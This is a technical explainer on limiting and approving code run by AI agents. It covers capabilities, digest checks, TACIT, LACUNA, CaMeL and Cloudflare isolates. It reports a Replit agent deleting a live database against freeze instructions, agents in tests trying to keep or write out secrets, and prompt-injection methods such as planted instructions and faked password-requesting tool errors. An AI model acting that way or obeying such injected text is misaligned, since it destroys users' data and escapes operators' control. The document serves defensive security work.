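# Capability-based access control and digest-bound approval for code that AI agents load or write at runtime

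## Background: approving exact code and limiting what code can reach

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, call services, and run programs. During a task, an agent writes or loads much of the code it runs, so nobody could have reviewed that code when the agent was installed. Two methods from computer security are relevant here. Capability-based access control limits what a piece of code can reach. Digest-bound approval lets code run only while it remains byte-for-byte identical to the code someone approved.

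Suppose a user keeps monthly sales figures in a folder called `sales` and asks a coding agent to summarise March. The agent writes a Python script, `report.py`, which opens `sales/march.csv`, adds up the columns using a small module, `totals.py`, and writes the result to `summary.txt`. The agent then sends a request to run the script to the *harness*, the program around the model that offers it tools, checks its requests and carries them out. If the harness allows the request, `report.py` runs under the user's account.

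Whether a script is the one the user approved and what it can reach while running are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. The user may have missed a harmful line before approving, so the approved script itself can do harm. A script that can reach only a single folder may still not be the one the user approved, and it could put false numbers in the summary.

Neither question depends on what the model intended. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it limits its actions, and that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action.

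Agents pick up code in other ways too. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting such programs to agents. It often runs on the user's machine. The same two questions apply to all of these, though `report.py` is easier to follow.

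### Ambient authority and object capabilities

When `report.py` asks the operating system to open `sales/march.csv`, it presents no credential. The system checks that the user whose account the script runs under may read the file, then opens it. The script could open the user's private SSH key the same way. *Ambient authority* means the rights a program has because of whose account it runs under, without being given them for the task. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for the right person and nobody chooses which right to use.

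Miller (2006) uses Solitaire as an example in *Robust Composition*. The game needs some processor time, a window to draw in, the user's clicks and perhaps one file for the score. On an ordinary system it gets all of the user's permissions, so a corrupted copy could delete any of the user's files or search their email for something to sell. Agents make this worse because outsiders can influence what they do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) observe in *AGENTCAP* that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session. An attacker who plants instructions in a document the agent reads can misuse the permissions the agent already has, without breaking a permission check.

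An *object capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. Code without the reference cannot reach the resource. Miller shows the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's shell passes two names to `cp`, which has to look them up itself, so `cp` needs the right to open any file the user might ever name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` the open files. `cat` needs nothing else. (On Unix as it stands, both programs run with all of the user's authority anyway. The example is about how much they would need.)

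Henry Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn at MIT in 1966, though earlier machines had similar addressing. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded the permitted actions: read, read and write, or execute. A program referred to a segment by its entry number in the list, so it could not address a segment that was not listed.

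Miller's 2006 dissertation restated the model in terms of objects in a programming language, where one object can affect another only by sending messages along a reference it holds. An object can get a reference to another in only four ways: it starts with the reference, it creates the other object, its creator supplies the reference, or a third object that holds references to both passes it along. New code enters such a system through a *loader*, which takes the code and a set of references and returns a running program. The same `report.py` could therefore be powerful or nearly harmless, depending entirely on the references supplied with it.

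That only works if the references are the sole source of authority. Miller calls names in the code that lead to authority the launcher never supplied "magic names". Ordinary Python is full of them, such as the built-in `open` or anything a script gets by importing `os`. Giving `report.py` two file references achieves little if the script can still open other files. Something has to take the magic names away, such as an operating-system sandbox, a modified runtime or a compiler that rejects code that uses them.

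The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, such as read-only access to one folder. This is called *attenuation*. For example, the harness might hold full access to `sales` and give `report.py` an object that forwards read requests and refuses write requests.

The same technique provides revocation, which many researchers believed capability systems could not do. Miller and his co-authors traced the solution to David Redell's work of 1974. The harness can give the script a forwarder that passes its requests to the folder, and keep a switch that disables the forwarder. When the task ends, the harness turns the switch off. The script still holds its reference, but neither that reference nor any copy the script has passed to other programs works any longer. If the resource behind the forwarder ever gives out a direct reference to itself, however, the switch cannot disable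 that reference. Miller's remedy is a "membrane", which wraps every reference that crosses the boundary in either direction, so that one switch disables them all.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The staff gave a compiler the right to write files in the system directory SYSX so that it could store statistics there on how people used the language. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

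The compiler was a *confused deputy*: a program tricked into using its own rights for someone else. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put them there. It could check for the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one reference to the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The user could pass a reference to the billing file only if they already had one.

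`report.py` could make the same mistake. Suppose the March figures come from a supplier, and the script takes the name of its output file from the first line of the data. The supplier puts the path of the user's shell startup file on that line, and the script overwrites that file using the user's rights. If the script held only a reference to `summary.txt`, the supplier's text could not make it overwrite another file. Capabilities make this mistake easier to avoid but do not rule it out. Miller, Yee and Shapiro give the example of a program that holds distinct keys but tries them all on every door, which leaves it as easy to confuse as before. A harness that gives every script access to the whole home folder would have much the same problem.

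### What a digest identifies

None of this lets the harness check whether `report.py` is still the file the user read. To do that, it needs a *digest*, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any length. According to NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, the US government standard that specifies SHA-256, any change to the input will very probably change the digest, and it is infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest or two inputs that produce the same one. The last property matters most when the code's author is not trusted, because an author who could make two scripts with the same digest could get the harmless one approved and run the other.

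A digest identifies the exact bytes of a file, so binding approval to a digest guarantees that the file that runs is the one that was approved. The digest doesn't show whether the code is safe, since even a script that deletes the user's home folder has a valid one. Any judgement about safety comes from the approver, who may not have read the code.

*Digest-bound approval* is permission to run code that holds only while the code's digest equals the one recorded at approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture in Emmett Witchel's course *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), sets out such a record in a few lines of code. Adapted to the running example, it would look like this:

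```
digest     SHA-256 of report.py
approver   the signed-in user
issued     14:00
expires    14:15
nonce      128 random bits, good for one use
```

In the lecture, the digest covers an "intent", an exact description of one effect, rather than only a file. In the worked example, a makeup quiz, the intent lists the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. It also includes the conditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. Approving a goal such as "fix the grades" would leave the agent to decide all of that later.

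Just before execution, the program checks the record again. The current time must be before the expiry, which the lecture sets at 15 minutes. The digest of what is about to run must match the recorded one. The nonce, a random number that works once, must be unused; otherwise a single approval to email the summary could be used to send it ten times. The program also confirms that the conditions the approver relied on still hold. If any check fails, it stops and prepares a new intent for a person to review. The person's new decision is called *re-approval*, and it is required because approved code, or something it depends on, has changed. A program *fails closed* when it refuses to proceed because it cannot complete a check. The lecture requires this because an approver who cannot be reached has not given permission.

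This lecture is teaching material and reports no trial, but it starts from a real incident. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live SaaStr database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The database was later restored. The lecture identifies several missing safeguards. Approval failed because no human saw the exact database change before it ran, and the agent's reach was not limited because one credential gave access to both the test data and the live data.

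The lecture also calls an approval "a capability with a narrow lifetime", a looser sense of the word than the one used here. The record above lets `report.py` start but gives the script no reference to anything, and under an ordinary account the script would run with all of the user's rights.

### The two controls together

Put together, the rule for running code $c$ at time $t$ is:

$$\text{run}(c,t) \iff H(c)=d \;\wedge\; \text{valid}(a,t) \;\wedge\; U(c)\subseteq G$$

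Here $H$ is the hash function, $a$ is the approval, $d$ is the digest recorded in the approval, $U(c)$ is the set of resources the code uses, and $G$ is the set of capabilities granted to the code. The formula means that the code's hash matches the recorded digest, the approval has not expired or been used up, and the code uses nothing outside its grants.

The harness can test the first two conditions before the code starts. It can't generally do this for the third, because there is no general way to list every resource a program will use by reading it. A capability system enforces the third condition as the program runs. The code holds only the references in $G$, so an attempt to use anything else fails. It makes sense to include $G$ in the approval too. Otherwise, a script that the user approved for reading one folder could later run with the same digest but with permission to write to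 every folder.

Both mechanisms depend on the *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the digest check, these include the code that computes and compares hashes, the clock, and the files where the harness keeps approvals and spent nonces. For capabilities, they include whatever stops a program from forging a reference. The agent must stay outside this set. If its ordinary file-editing tool can write to the approvals file, the agent can approve `report.py` for itself.

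The line of `report.py` that opens the sales data uses mode `"r"`, for reading. Changing that one character to `"w"` would make Python empty the file as soon as it opened it. But the change also means the script no longer matches its approved digest, so the harness blocks it and requests re-approval. Without the digest check, the script would start, but it would still fail when it tried to open the file for writing, because its capability for the folder is read-only.

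The two checks give different results for other one-character edits. If someone changes a tax rate from 1.2 to 1.3, the script needs exactly the same resources as before, so it passes the capability check but fails the digest check. The script also fails the digest check if someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, so the user has to approve it again even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

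### Changes the digest does not cover

Now suppose `report.py` stays the same but `totals.py`, the module it imports, changes, perhaps because the agent edited it for another task or the user pulled a colleague's changes. The digest of `report.py` still matches and the approval hasn't expired, so the script starts, loads the new `totals.py`, and runs code that nobody approved.

The hash function worked correctly, but the *digest coverage*, the set of files, arguments and settings that go into the digest, left out some of what affects what runs. An import is a name, and Python finds the code for that name when the script runs. Miller notes that most loaders work this way, looking up a name in a namespace that everyone shares, and that the Unix call that starts a program does the same with a file name. Hashing `totals.py` too and approving the pair would be only a partial fix, because `totals.py`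 may import something else, and a changed search path can make Python load a different `totals.py`. The interpreter and the command-line arguments can also change. Each item added to the digest closes a way around the approval, but any change to that item then requires re-approval.

Capabilities provide better but incomplete protection in this case. The altered module runs inside `report.py` and can use only what `report.py` was given, so it still cannot read the SSH key, but it can write anything to `summary.txt`.

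Even when the approval covers every file, a file can change after the check. Suppose the harness hashes both files, finds that they match, and then tells Python to run `report.py`. Python opens the files again by name a moment later. If something has replaced one of them in the meantime, the new code runs under the old approval. The time between checking something and using it is the *check-to-use gap*, which security researchers also call TOCTOU, for time of check to time of use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) traces the problem to work by Bishop and Dilger in 1996 on races in file access, and shows that it also occurs between an agent's tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 multi-step tasks in settings such as banking and office work and judged by hand that 56 of them left room for such a change. In tasks set in the messaging program Slack, merging the check and the action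 into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Combining this with two other defences cut the average from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 across all 66 tasks.

A program that swaps files in a loop can exploit a gap much shorter than seven hundredths of a second. The recheck in the Texas lecture has the same weakness if the program that executes the intent then fetches the file again. A cleaner solution for code is to read `report.py` and `totals.py` once into a copy that no other program can change, then hash and run that copy. Keeping the original file open between the check and the run is not enough, because another program may be able to rewrite its contents in place.

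## TACIT: a compiler checks what agent-written code may use

Hashing a private copy of `report.py` fixes which code runs, but the script can still open every file the user can, because Python's magic names give it access to them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with those names by having the agent write in Scala 3, whose compiler checks a program before it runs. The paper's system, TACIT, is an MCP server from the Swiss university EPFL that existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to without modification. The agent sends TACIT a snippet of Scala. If the snippet passes the compiler's checks, TACIT runs it and returns the result; otherwise, the agent gets the compiler's error message and can try again. Snippets that pass can access files, other programs and the network only through a small library.

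A person reviews what the library offers and what the agent may reach, and the compiler checks every snippet against those limits. When the agent changes its script, the compiler checks the new version, but nobody approves individual snippets or changes to them. TACIT would therefore not detect the changed tax rate from the earlier example.

### Capture sets

A *type* tells the compiler what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala's *capture checking* adds a list of capabilities to the type. Odersky and colleagues introduce it with a function that writes to a file (comments added):

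```
def writeOutput(fs: FileSystem^) =
  // fs gives access to a folder
  val f = fs.access("OUTPUT.md")
  // f gives access to one file in it
  f.write("The answer is 42.")
```

The `^` tells the compiler to track `fs`. Suppose the program then creates a smaller function, `(s: String) => f.write(s)`, that writes any text it receives to the same file. Most typed languages would describe it as a function that takes text and returns nothing, but Scala gives it the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The part in braces is the *capture set*, which should include every capability the function uses and may include some it never uses. The compiler usually works out the set itself.

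A function with an empty capture set is *pure*, written `String -> Unit`. It holds no capabilities, so it cannot write to a file, send a message or print. For a type $A$ and capabilities $f$ and $g$, the compiler applies this ordering:

$$A \;<:\; A^{\{f\}} \;<:\; A^{\{f,g\}} \;<:\; A^{\{\text{any}\}}$$

The symbol $<:$ means that a value of the type on the left can go wherever the program expects the type on the right. A pure function can therefore go anywhere, but a function that captures `f` cannot go where the program requires a pure one.

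In one test run, an agent tried to save the contents of a confidential document like this:

```
classifiedRecs.map { content =>
  outFile.write(content)
}
```

Here `map` accepts only pure functions. The compiler required `String -> Unit`, found `String ->{outFile} Unit`, and rejected the snippet before any of it ran. The write may have been harmless, since the output file was itself in the project's `secrets` folder, but the rule concerns which capabilities the function holds, not where the text would end up. The library has a separate function, `writeClassified`, for saving confidential text to a protected file.

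### Comparing contracts without reading them

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to compare some contracts and summarise the changes. The contracts are confidential, and the agent runs on a cloud model that must not see them. Their text may also contain instructions planted to mislead the agent. An ordinary sandbox does not prevent a leak, because the agent has permission both to read the contracts and to call the cloud model, so it can pass text from one to the other.

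TACIT gives the agent a document database, an output file, a tool for comparing texts, and a function called `chat`. This function sends text to a second model that the user trusts, which has no tools and keeps no record of earlier requests. The database returns each contract inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which has three methods:

- `reveal` returns the text, but only to code holding a `CanAccess` capability, which the agent does not have.
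- `map` applies a pure function to the text and wraps the result.
- `aggregate` combines two wrapped values into one wrapped pair.

The cloud model wrote the agent's program without receiving any text from the old or new version of the contract. The program fetches both versions and combines them with `aggregate`. It calls `map` with the comparison tool to get a wrapped list of differences, then calls `map` again with a function that uses the second model to write a summary. It saves the wrapped summary to a protected file.

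If the program prints the summary, the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the real text. The wrapper also lasts between turns, so if the user then asks how long the summary is, the agent can compute the length with `map` without receiving the number.

Planted instructions also have less effect. A sentence in a contract telling the agent to email the user's files reaches only the second model, which cannot send email. The sentence could still make that model write a misleading summary, and the guarantee Odersky and colleagues give does not cover wrong answers.

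### Capabilities that end with their block

A program gets access to a folder by calling `requestFileSystem` with the folder's path and a block of code. The library creates a capability, passes it to the block as `fs` and ends it when the block returns. An agent might try to keep the access by returning a function that reads a file later. That function's type would have to list `fs`, but the block's result type cannot mention `fs` because it does not exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. In the tests, one agent broke this rule by trying to return a list of file handles. TACIT needs no switch like the one in Redell's forwarder, because no usable reference leaves the block.

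Opening a folder also requires a tracked capability for input and output, so a function inside `map` cannot open a new folder and copy a secret into it. Some checks must wait until the program runs. For example, the compiler cannot always know which path a program will construct, so the library checks then that each path lies inside the requested folder.

The agent's code chooses which folder, commands and internet hosts to request, so TACIT's operator has to set outer limits. The project's instructions from March 2026, lampepfl's *TACIT*, list no setting that limits folders or hosts. An October 2026 copy on a directory of MCP servers, Glama's *TACIT*, describes several such settings. Folder requests must now stay within the server's working directory unless the operator chooses otherwise. Network requests have no default limit, so if the operator doesn't list permitted hosts, the only limit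 is the list the agent wrote.

The folder capability is also broader than `report.py` needs. In the published interface, a file handle allows reading, writing and deleting together. The earlier edit that emptied `march.csv` would therefore pass TACIT's check. The operator could add a read-only version to the library.

Unlike the classical model, TACIT allows global capabilities, which any part of a program can name. The classical model forbids them because it controls access only by controlling which code receives a reference, and all code already has a reference to a global capability. In Scala, a function's type shows which global capabilities it uses. A function that prints through the global object `Console.out` has the type `() ->{Console.out} Unit`, so the compiler rejects it where the program requires a pure function. With global capabilities, programmers don't have to pass every capability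 through a long chain of functions, which usually means rewriting much of an existing codebase. But nothing restricts a global capability in ordinary agent code, so putting one in the agent's environment amounts to granting it to every snippet.

### Safe mode and the trusted components

Full Scala has features that make the compiler lose track of capabilities. A type cast, for instance, tells the compiler to treat a value as a different type, and could relabel a function that writes files as pure. TACIT therefore requires a restricted form of the language. The reference page Scala's *Safe Mode* lists six restrictions:

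1. Code may not use unchecked casts or pattern matches, because they can drop capabilities from a type.
2. Code may not use the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains ways around capture checking.
3. Code may not use `@unchecked` annotations, which turn off compiler checks.
4. Code may not use runtime reflection, which looks up and calls other code by name while the program runs.
5. Capture checking must be on and must track changes to stored data. Otherwise a function that looked pure could leave a secret in a shared variable.
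6. Code may use global objects only if they are safe themselves. This removes magic names such as Java's file and network classes.

In TACIT's threat model, the cloud model may be an attacker, and may cooperate fully with whoever planted an instruction. The agent's setup, all the code the agent submits, and any text from files, websites or tools are also untrusted. TACIT is designed to stop such an attacker from moving classified data to an unauthorised place, and planted text from causing actions outside the agent's capabilities.

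The trusted computing base consists of the Scala compiler, the capability library, the runtime that executes the code and, if the user has one, the local model that processes classified text. The type system can ensure that this model receives no tools, but it can't stop the service running the model from retaining the text, so the operator has to prevent that separately.

The operator also has to disable the agent's other tools, because an agent that still has shell access can bypass TACIT. For Claude Code, lampepfl recommends disabling the built-in tools for shell commands, files and web pages.

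The way TACIT enforces safe mode has also changed. According to the March instructions, a separate program searched the snippet's text for forbidden patterns, and the developers planned to switch to the compiler's own safe mode. A text search can miss forbidden code written in an unexpected way. The October copy from Glama lists the compiler's safe mode as on by default, alongside the text search.

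### Experiments

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They ran the agent on two cloud models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, and gave each model 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the functions described in a README or summarising a confidential incident report. They combined each task with 10 prompt-injection attacks. Some attacks hid instructions in code comments, some faked tool errors that needed a password to fix, and some supplied finished Scala code for reading the secrets. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them.

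That made 131 trials per model, which the researchers ran once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. They counted a leak whenever secret content appeared in the agent's output. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials, both involving a user who pretended to have authority, and MiniMax did so in 11 trials, three with injection attacks and eight with malicious requests, of which there were 11 in total.

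The wrapper did not make the agents worse at the legitimate tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may come from their setup, in which the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

The MiniMax results are better evidence for the type system than the Sonnet results. Sonnet resisted all 120 injection trials even without the wrapper, so those trials can't show that the wrapper helped it. The attacks were also mostly attempts to persuade the model to leak something, which makes them a weaker test of whether an attacker could find a bug in the compiler or library.

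A second set of experiments tested whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. The researchers compared ordinary tool calls with Scala programs on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. They ran each task 10 times and tested three models: gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Scala did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-120b on retail tasks, from 53.3% to 57.0%. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets needed another attempt after a compiler error, and one or two attempts were usually enough. Compiling a typical snippet took less than a second.

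On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 43.3% with ordinary tools and 41.7% with TACIT, a difference of about five bugs.

The τ²-bench result is limited evidence about the effect of capabilities. The published functions for that benchmark, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, list no capabilities, so the agents were mainly writing ordinary typed Scala. Odersky and colleagues attribute the improvement to clearer result types and useful compiler errors. SWE-bench Lite did require capabilities for files and commands, and its score fell slightly, but they tested only one model on it.

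### Where the guarantee stops

Library authors sometimes need features that safe mode forbids. The Scala reference gives the example of a cache that saves a function's results in a variable the compiler does not track. This is safe if the variable holds only earlier results and the function always gives the same answer for the same input. The programmer checks this and marks the code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe. Agents cannot use this annotation in their own code, according to *Safe Scala*, an introduction by the software consultancy VirtusLab. If a programmer marks unsafe code by mistake, any snippet that can call it may be able to bypass the checks.

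Safe mode also allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. Tracking them all in types would be impractical, because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause an exception almost anywhere. But an exception can reveal information about a secret, for example if a function inside `map` fails only when a secret key starts with "A". TACIT therefore catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which can stay inside the wrapper. This makes mistakes harder to notice. In one set of experiments, the researchers had to warn agents that if a function failed inside `map`, the user would see nothing and the program would appear to have worked.

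Timing can also leak information, and TACIT does not try to prevent such leaks. For example, a function could take longer to run when one bit of a secret is 1. Odersky and colleagues describe this as a leak of a single bit, but an agent that can submit many snippets could use the same method to leak other bits.

The compiler's guarantee ends when a snippet starts another program. An example in the library's documentation gives an agent permission to run `pip` and `python`. Python brings back all the magic names that safe mode removed, so this permission gives the agent most of the user's authority unless a sandbox restricts it. Odersky and colleagues recommend a narrow list of commands and, where security is critical, a sandbox as well.

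`Classified` stops an agent from reading secrets but not from changing files. An agent can wrap any text in `Classified` and write it to a protected file. Glama gives the example of `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that can log in to an account. An agent could add an attacker's key to that file without reading any secret. The October version has a setting that blocks all writes to protected files, but it is off by default.

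The language features are also new, and Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". TACIT's build downloads the latest nightly compiler, so part of the trusted computing base can change from one build to the next. The installer does compare each TACIT file it downloads with a published SHA-256 digest, and it refuses to install the file if the digest is missing or different.

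Researchers have computer-checked proofs that the core of capture checking is sound. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a proof, checked in the Lean 4 proof assistant, for an extension that lets programmers restrict capabilities by kind. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode needs a further argument to show that it delivers the properties they want.

Someone also has to write the harness. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala and needs a programmer who understands capture checking. Each new set of tools needs its own typed interface, which took a few hundred lines for the airline and retail tasks. Agents can help write these interfaces, but a person should review them. The operator has to decide which data to classify. VirtusLab warns that an agent becomes much less useful if it cannot read the emails and documents it is supposed to work with.

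### LACUNA and CaMeL

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from separate snippets to the program that runs the agent. A developer leaves a hole in the program by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of the result. When the program reaches that point, a model writes code to fill the hole. The compiler checks the new code as though the developer had written it there.

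The variables and functions available at the hole, its *scope*, are therefore the agent's permissions. If a file capability is in scope and a network capability isn't, the generated code can read the file but cannot send its contents over the network. The compiler accepts or rejects the generated code as a whole. In one example, the model wrote code that subtracted 50 from a balance and then returned text where the program needed a number. The compiler rejected it, so the balance stayed at 100. Plain Python would have changed the balance before the wrong result was detected.

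This still depends on the developer keeping the scope small. Code can also get around it by using reflection or starting other programs, so Zhao and colleagues recommend safe mode. Their agents did worse than ordinary tool-calling agents on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks and the ordinary agent solved 90.0%. The paper calls these results "on par", which is hard to accept given the 14-point gap. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scores were 29.1% and 33.2%, and the compiler rejected 89% of that model's code in the telecom tasks.

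CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tracks data while a program runs. One model writes a plan in a restricted version of Python, and another extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks that origin when the plan calls a tool. It could, for example, refuse to email a summary to an address that came from a supplier's file. (The research system Agent libOS also uses information-flow labels.)

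Odersky and colleagues note that CaMeL's version of Python does not let the agent define its own functions. If it did, checking the whole program in advance could take time that grows exponentially with the program's size. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even the restricted language inherits Python features, such as reflection, that make programs hard to analyse, and proposes a purpose-built language instead. TACIT's agents can write their own functions because each function's type states which capabilities it holds, so the compiler can check one part of a program at a time. CaMeL's labels also disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, whereas TACIT keeps classified text out of the main model's conversation.

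All three systems have published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The percentages below show the share of user tasks completed in each of AgentDojo's four settings. The last column shows the number of successful attacks out of about 950 attempts per row.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
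| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

The benchmark recorded only one successful attack on TACIT, and that was because of how it scores attacks. An attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks on LACUNA succeeded and that their system does not stop a misled model from misusing a capability it legitimately has.

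Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task scores comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT's completion rate was 28.5 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on Workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL failed almost all travel tasks, while TACIT did not.

Pure functions may also have contributed less to TACIT's security here than in the contracts example. The banking function `sendMoney` lists no capability in its type, and the agents' instructions warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. TACIT's protection in these trials probably came mostly from keeping the planted text away from the model that wrote the code.

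## Cloudflare Dynamic Workers and Hardened JavaScript: generated code gets only the objects it is handed

TACIT depends on a compiler that traces capabilities through types. JavaScript has no such compiler, but a program that loads JavaScript can choose which objects the new code starts with. The code fails when it tries to use an object it never received. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs, controls which objects each script receives by starting a separate instance of the JavaScript engine for it. An older approach, Hardened JavaScript, keeps all the code in one instance and changes the language environment around it.

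### A fresh isolate for each script

A *Worker* is a program that runs on Cloudflare's servers. A *Dynamic Worker* is one that another Worker, the loader, creates at runtime from code it holds as text, which an agent may have written a second earlier. The loader does the harness's job of deciding what that code may use. The feature entered open beta for paying customers in March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026).

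Each Dynamic Worker runs in an *isolate*, an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, compares isolates with containers, the packaged Linux environments that most agent developers use as sandboxes. Containers take hundreds of milliseconds to start and use hundreds of megabytes of memory, which tempts operators to reuse one for several tasks. An isolate starts so quickly and uses so little memory that the loader can run one script in it and then discard it.

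Cloudflare built Dynamic Workers for a technique that Varda and Pai introduced in *Code Mode* in September 2025. Normally a model calls tools one at a time and reads every result. In Code Mode, the harness turns the tools into a TypeScript API and gives the model a single tool that runs code. The model writes a script that calls several tools, then reads only the script's final output. Varda and his co-authors report that converting one MCP server this way cut token use by 81%. Cloudflare turned Code Mode on by default in its MCP portals, which put several MCP servers behind one connection (Cloudflare, 2026).

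### A query function without the password

Suppose the sales figures are in a database and the agent writes `report.js` instead of `report.py`. The loader knows the database password. Following the pattern in Cloudflare's *Bindings*, its programmer could define one function for the script to call:

```
export class Sales extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async getMonth(month) {
    const { region } = this.ctx.props;
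    return queryDatabase(
      this.env.DB_PASSWORD,
      "SELECT amount FROM sales " +
      "WHERE region = ? AND month = ?",
      [region, month]);
  }
}
```

Here `queryDatabase` stands for any ordinary database library. The loader then starts the script:

```
const sales = ctx.exports.Sales({
  props: { region: "north" }
});
const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: "2026-10-14",
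  mainModule: "report.js",
  modules: { "report.js": agentCode },
  env: { SALES: sales },
  globalOutbound: null
});
```

Inside `report.js`, the agent can write `await env.SALES.getMonth("2026-03")` and add up the rows. `SALES` is a *binding*, an object that the loader places in the script's environment. The script holds only a *stub*, which forwards calls to the loader. The runtime runs `getMonth` there and sends back the rows. The password and the region never enter the isolate, because the loader's `env` and the script's `env` are different objects.

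A stub has no global name and code cannot forge a stub, so a script can get one only by receiving it. That makes the stub an object capability, and an attenuated one, because the loader can run any query but the script can only read one region's figures. The script can't delete a row because `Sales` has no method for that, and it can't inject a command through the month because the `?` makes the database treat the month as data. A method that accepted any SQL text would protect the data much less, because the script would be limited to reading only if the database account behind the password was.

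This setup does not track the sales figures after `report.js` reads them. The script can return every row to the model or pass the rows to any other binding it holds. If the loader also supplied a chat room, the script could post the figures there. TACIT, by contrast, can keep confidential text inside a wrapper.

### Switching off the network

The last line of the loader's code sets `globalOutbound` to `null`, which makes `fetch()` and `connect()` throw errors, so the script can reach the outside world only through its bindings. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, a script loaded without this line inherits the loader's network access, which usually means the whole public internet. Even then, the script can't reach services that exist only as bindings, because, as Cloudflare explains, they have no URL to pass to `fetch()`.

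Some libraries need to make ordinary web requests, which the loader can route through a gateway that adds the secret token. The example in Cloudflare's *Egress control* adds a token to requests for one host and forwards all other requests unchanged. A script behind that gateway never receives the token, but unless the programmer adds restrictions, it can use the token for anything the service permits and send any data it retrieves to any other host. Varda and colleagues prefer bindings because a filter on web requests has to interpret every request the service accepts, while a wrapper need only contain the functions the programmer wants to allow.

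### What happens when the script changes

As with TACIT, nobody approves the script. The `load()` function creates a new Dynamic Worker on every call, so an edited `report.js` runs immediately with the same bindings.

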